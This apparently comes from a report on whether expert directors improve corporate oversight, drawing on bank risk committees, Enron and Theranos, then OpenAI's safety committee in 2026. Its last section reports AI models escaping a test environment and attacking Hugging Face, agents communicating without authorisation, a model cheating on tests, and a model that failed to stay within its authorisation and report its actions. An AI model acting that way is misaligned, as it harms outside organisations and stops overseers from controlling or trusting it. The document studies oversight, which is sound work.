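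The strongest evidence on a mandate comes from the United States. The Dodd-Frank Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee with an expert member. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel and colleagues (2024) compared banks on either side of that threshold. They also compared banks that already had a risk committee with banks that set one up because of the law. Neither comparison showed that the requirement made banks less risky, as measured by swings in their share prices and by other indicators.

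Data on large US banks from 2003 to 2018 suggest that the apparent benefits of risk expertise depend on which banks chose to seek it. At banks that had voluntarily set up a risk committee before 2010, more risk expertise on the committee was associated with fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken. At banks that set one up in 2010 or later, it was associated with higher profits but also higher loan losses. The measure of expertise was loose, since it counted anyone with an MBA.

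These results are a warning to anyone who expects a requirement to work as well as a voluntary choice, but they do not show that expert seats are useless:

- The law introduced the committee and its expert together, so nobody can isolate the expert's effect.
- Some banks had probably gone without a committee because their business was simple, which is not true of a frontier AI developer.
- A good committee may let a bank take more risk safely, so the level of risk is an imperfect measure of oversight.
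- Regulators introduced stress tests and other rules in the same years, which makes any one rule's effect harder to see.

A mandate can also change how directors spend their time. In 2017 interviews, chairs of risk committees at US financial companies estimated that regulatory matters took up just over half of their meetings. They rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Yet none of them wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee. They may have overrated committees they led, but several said they learned about problems directly from the chief risk officer rather than through the chief executive. An AI safety committee would need the same access, and a regulator could help by limiting paperwork.

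### How expertise becomes a credential

A vetting body cannot observe good judgment directly, so it has to use something it can check, such as a degree or a previous job, and it may easily choose the wrong criterion. In Hau and Thum's data, degrees in business and economics had no detectable relationship with a bank's losses, so a law requiring them in 2007 would probably not have reduced those losses.

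Companies then recruit people who have whatever the vetting body checks. Hau and colleagues want supervisors to measure and report board competence, but their scoring system would be easy to exploit. Someone who spent one year after 1990 on the bank's New York trading desk would earn all six points for finance experience. A government examiner who had inspected banks for 30 years, but had never worked for one or traded, would earn none. The score may have been informative in 2008 because no bank had a reason to raise it, but it would become less informative if supervisors rewarded high scores.

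Expert credentials can reassure outsiders. DeFond and colleagues found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to their audit committees, so investors seem to take some credentials seriously. If regulators and journalists also watch a company less closely because its board includes a named expert, a credential without useful expertise behind it is worse than no credential. Inspectors of English hospital trusts made a similar mistake when they accepted well-kept files as proof that directors were fit for their roles.

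An accounting expert chaired Enron's audit committee when the energy company collapsed in December 2001. Robert Jaedicke, an emeritus professor of accounting and former dean of Stanford's business school, had been a director since 1985. US Senate investigators reported in 2002 that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the committee in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. The board also let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run partnerships that traded with Enron, and the committee reviewed those deals only briefly.

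Jaedicke could certainly have understood Enron's accounts, but he and his colleagues relied heavily on what managers and the auditor told them. A committee of laypeople would probably have done no better. Still, Enron would easily have met the later rule on financial experts.

The directors of Theranos, a blood-testing company, were eminent in the wrong fields. At various times they included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired general James Mattis. Two others, the heart surgeon Bill Frist and the former head of the Centers for Disease Control William Foege, had medical backgrounds, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. In 2014 Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked at Theranos, told him that its tests were unreliable. Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. In 2022 a jury convicted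 her of defrauding investors.

A laboratory specialist on the board could have asked Theranos to run the same blood samples on its own device and on a standard machine. The comparison might have exposed the problem, but Holmes controlled almost all the votes and could have replaced any director who asked for it. A rule requiring "medical experience" would not have ensured that the board had such a specialist, because Frist and Foege would have satisfied it.

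Hau and colleagues make a similar point about Credit Suisse, which almost failed in 2023. In 2015 its vice chair became Severin Schwan, the head of the drug company Roche, who had no deep knowledge of finance. Anthropic's safety and risk committee also includes the head of a Swiss drug company, Vas Narasimhan, though his experience is more relevant to that committee's work. The Credit Suisse case is also weak evidence, because it is a single bank that researchers picked after it got into trouble. But it does show that success in one complicated, regulated industry may not prepare a director for the risks of another.

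### Capture

Experts usually learn their subject in the industry they later oversee, or from people who work in it. They may come to share the industry's assumptions, even without a financial incentive. For example, an AI safety researcher on a board may accept that the company has to build the most powerful models in order to study them, because most of the researcher's colleagues believe it.

Directors' financial ties to the company make the problem worse. Enron paid John Wakeham, a British politician on its audit committee, $6,000 a month for consulting, and gave money to institutions where two other committee members worked. Senate investigators concluded that these kinds of ties had weakened the board's independence.

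OpenAI's first safety committee was at obvious risk of capture. The company set it up in May 2024 with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were OpenAI's own technical and policy experts, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). These staff members probably knew the models better than any outsider could, but they would have been reviewing their own work in front of their boss. The committee could only make recommendations to the board. Kolter, an outsider, took over as chair that September.

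Directors with no connection to the industry may know little about the business, which makes them depend even more on what managers tell them. Paul Flowers, who chaired the Co-operative Bank, did not think like a banker and did not know how big his bank was. The politicians on German bank boards mostly came from outside finance, and their banks lost more in the financial crisis. George Shultz, a director of Theranos, had no way to judge whether its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, or his grandson, who had worked there, was right about its blood tests.

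This reply is convincing when the board's job is to find mistakes. In that case, the risk of capture is a reason to choose experts from different places and pay them independently of management. The reply is weaker when the board has to decide how much danger the public should accept for a useful product. Expertise in model evaluation gives a director no special authority on that question, so a lawyer or doctor has an equal claim to a vote.

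Outsiders will find capture hard to detect. An expert who never votes against management may have given up asking difficult questions, or may have persuaded managers to change their plans before the vote.

### OpenAI's safety committee in 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the closest thing to a real test of expert oversight at a frontier AI developer. Kolter chaired it through a difficult 2026, and Paul Christiano joined in September. Outsiders know what OpenAI did during that period, but they know very little about the committee's part in it.

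In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers misalignment in training, unauthorised communication between agents and the safeguards on internal evaluations. The committee could not have prevented the attack by halting a release, because the attack happened during testing. But it also oversees OpenAI's other safety practices, so it could have asked beforehand how well OpenAI contained models during testing. METR had warned in June that another OpenAI model cheated on tests unusually often. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee discussed that warning.

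In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and began rewriting its safety framework. The release began in September. Both articles attribute the precautions to the company, and neither mentions the committee.

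Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). CBS News does not say in that article who made the decision.

The committee may still have been heavily involved, since companies often let managers announce decisions that the directors forced. The company may have shelved the model because the committee refused to approve it, because managers expected it to refuse, because managers applied their own standard, or because they wanted to avoid another scandal after the summer. Only the first two would be evidence that the committee made a difference, and neither would show that its members' expertise mattered.

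A comparison with Anthropic does little to show whether expertise improves oversight. Anthropic's board had no outside AI safety researcher, and Engadget reports that three of the company's models broke into three organisations. So a company with an expert chair and a company without one both had serious incidents within a few months. But they may have run very different numbers of risky tests, and one may have found more problems because it looked more carefully.

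Selection bias would remain even with better records. OpenAI created the committee within weeks of losing several safety researchers. A company that appoints experts when it is already in trouble may keep having more trouble than its competitors, no matter how good the experts are.

By November, OpenAI had tightened its safeguards and was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The committee may have demanded this, or engineers may have thought it obvious after July. Minutes could show which, if they recorded when the committee first asked for wider monitoring and what managers were proposing at the time. Similar minutes for GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether managers wanted to release the model before the committee saw the test results.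 If they did, and a question from Kolter or Christiano changed their minds, that would be the first good evidence that an expert director had improved oversight at a frontier AI developer.
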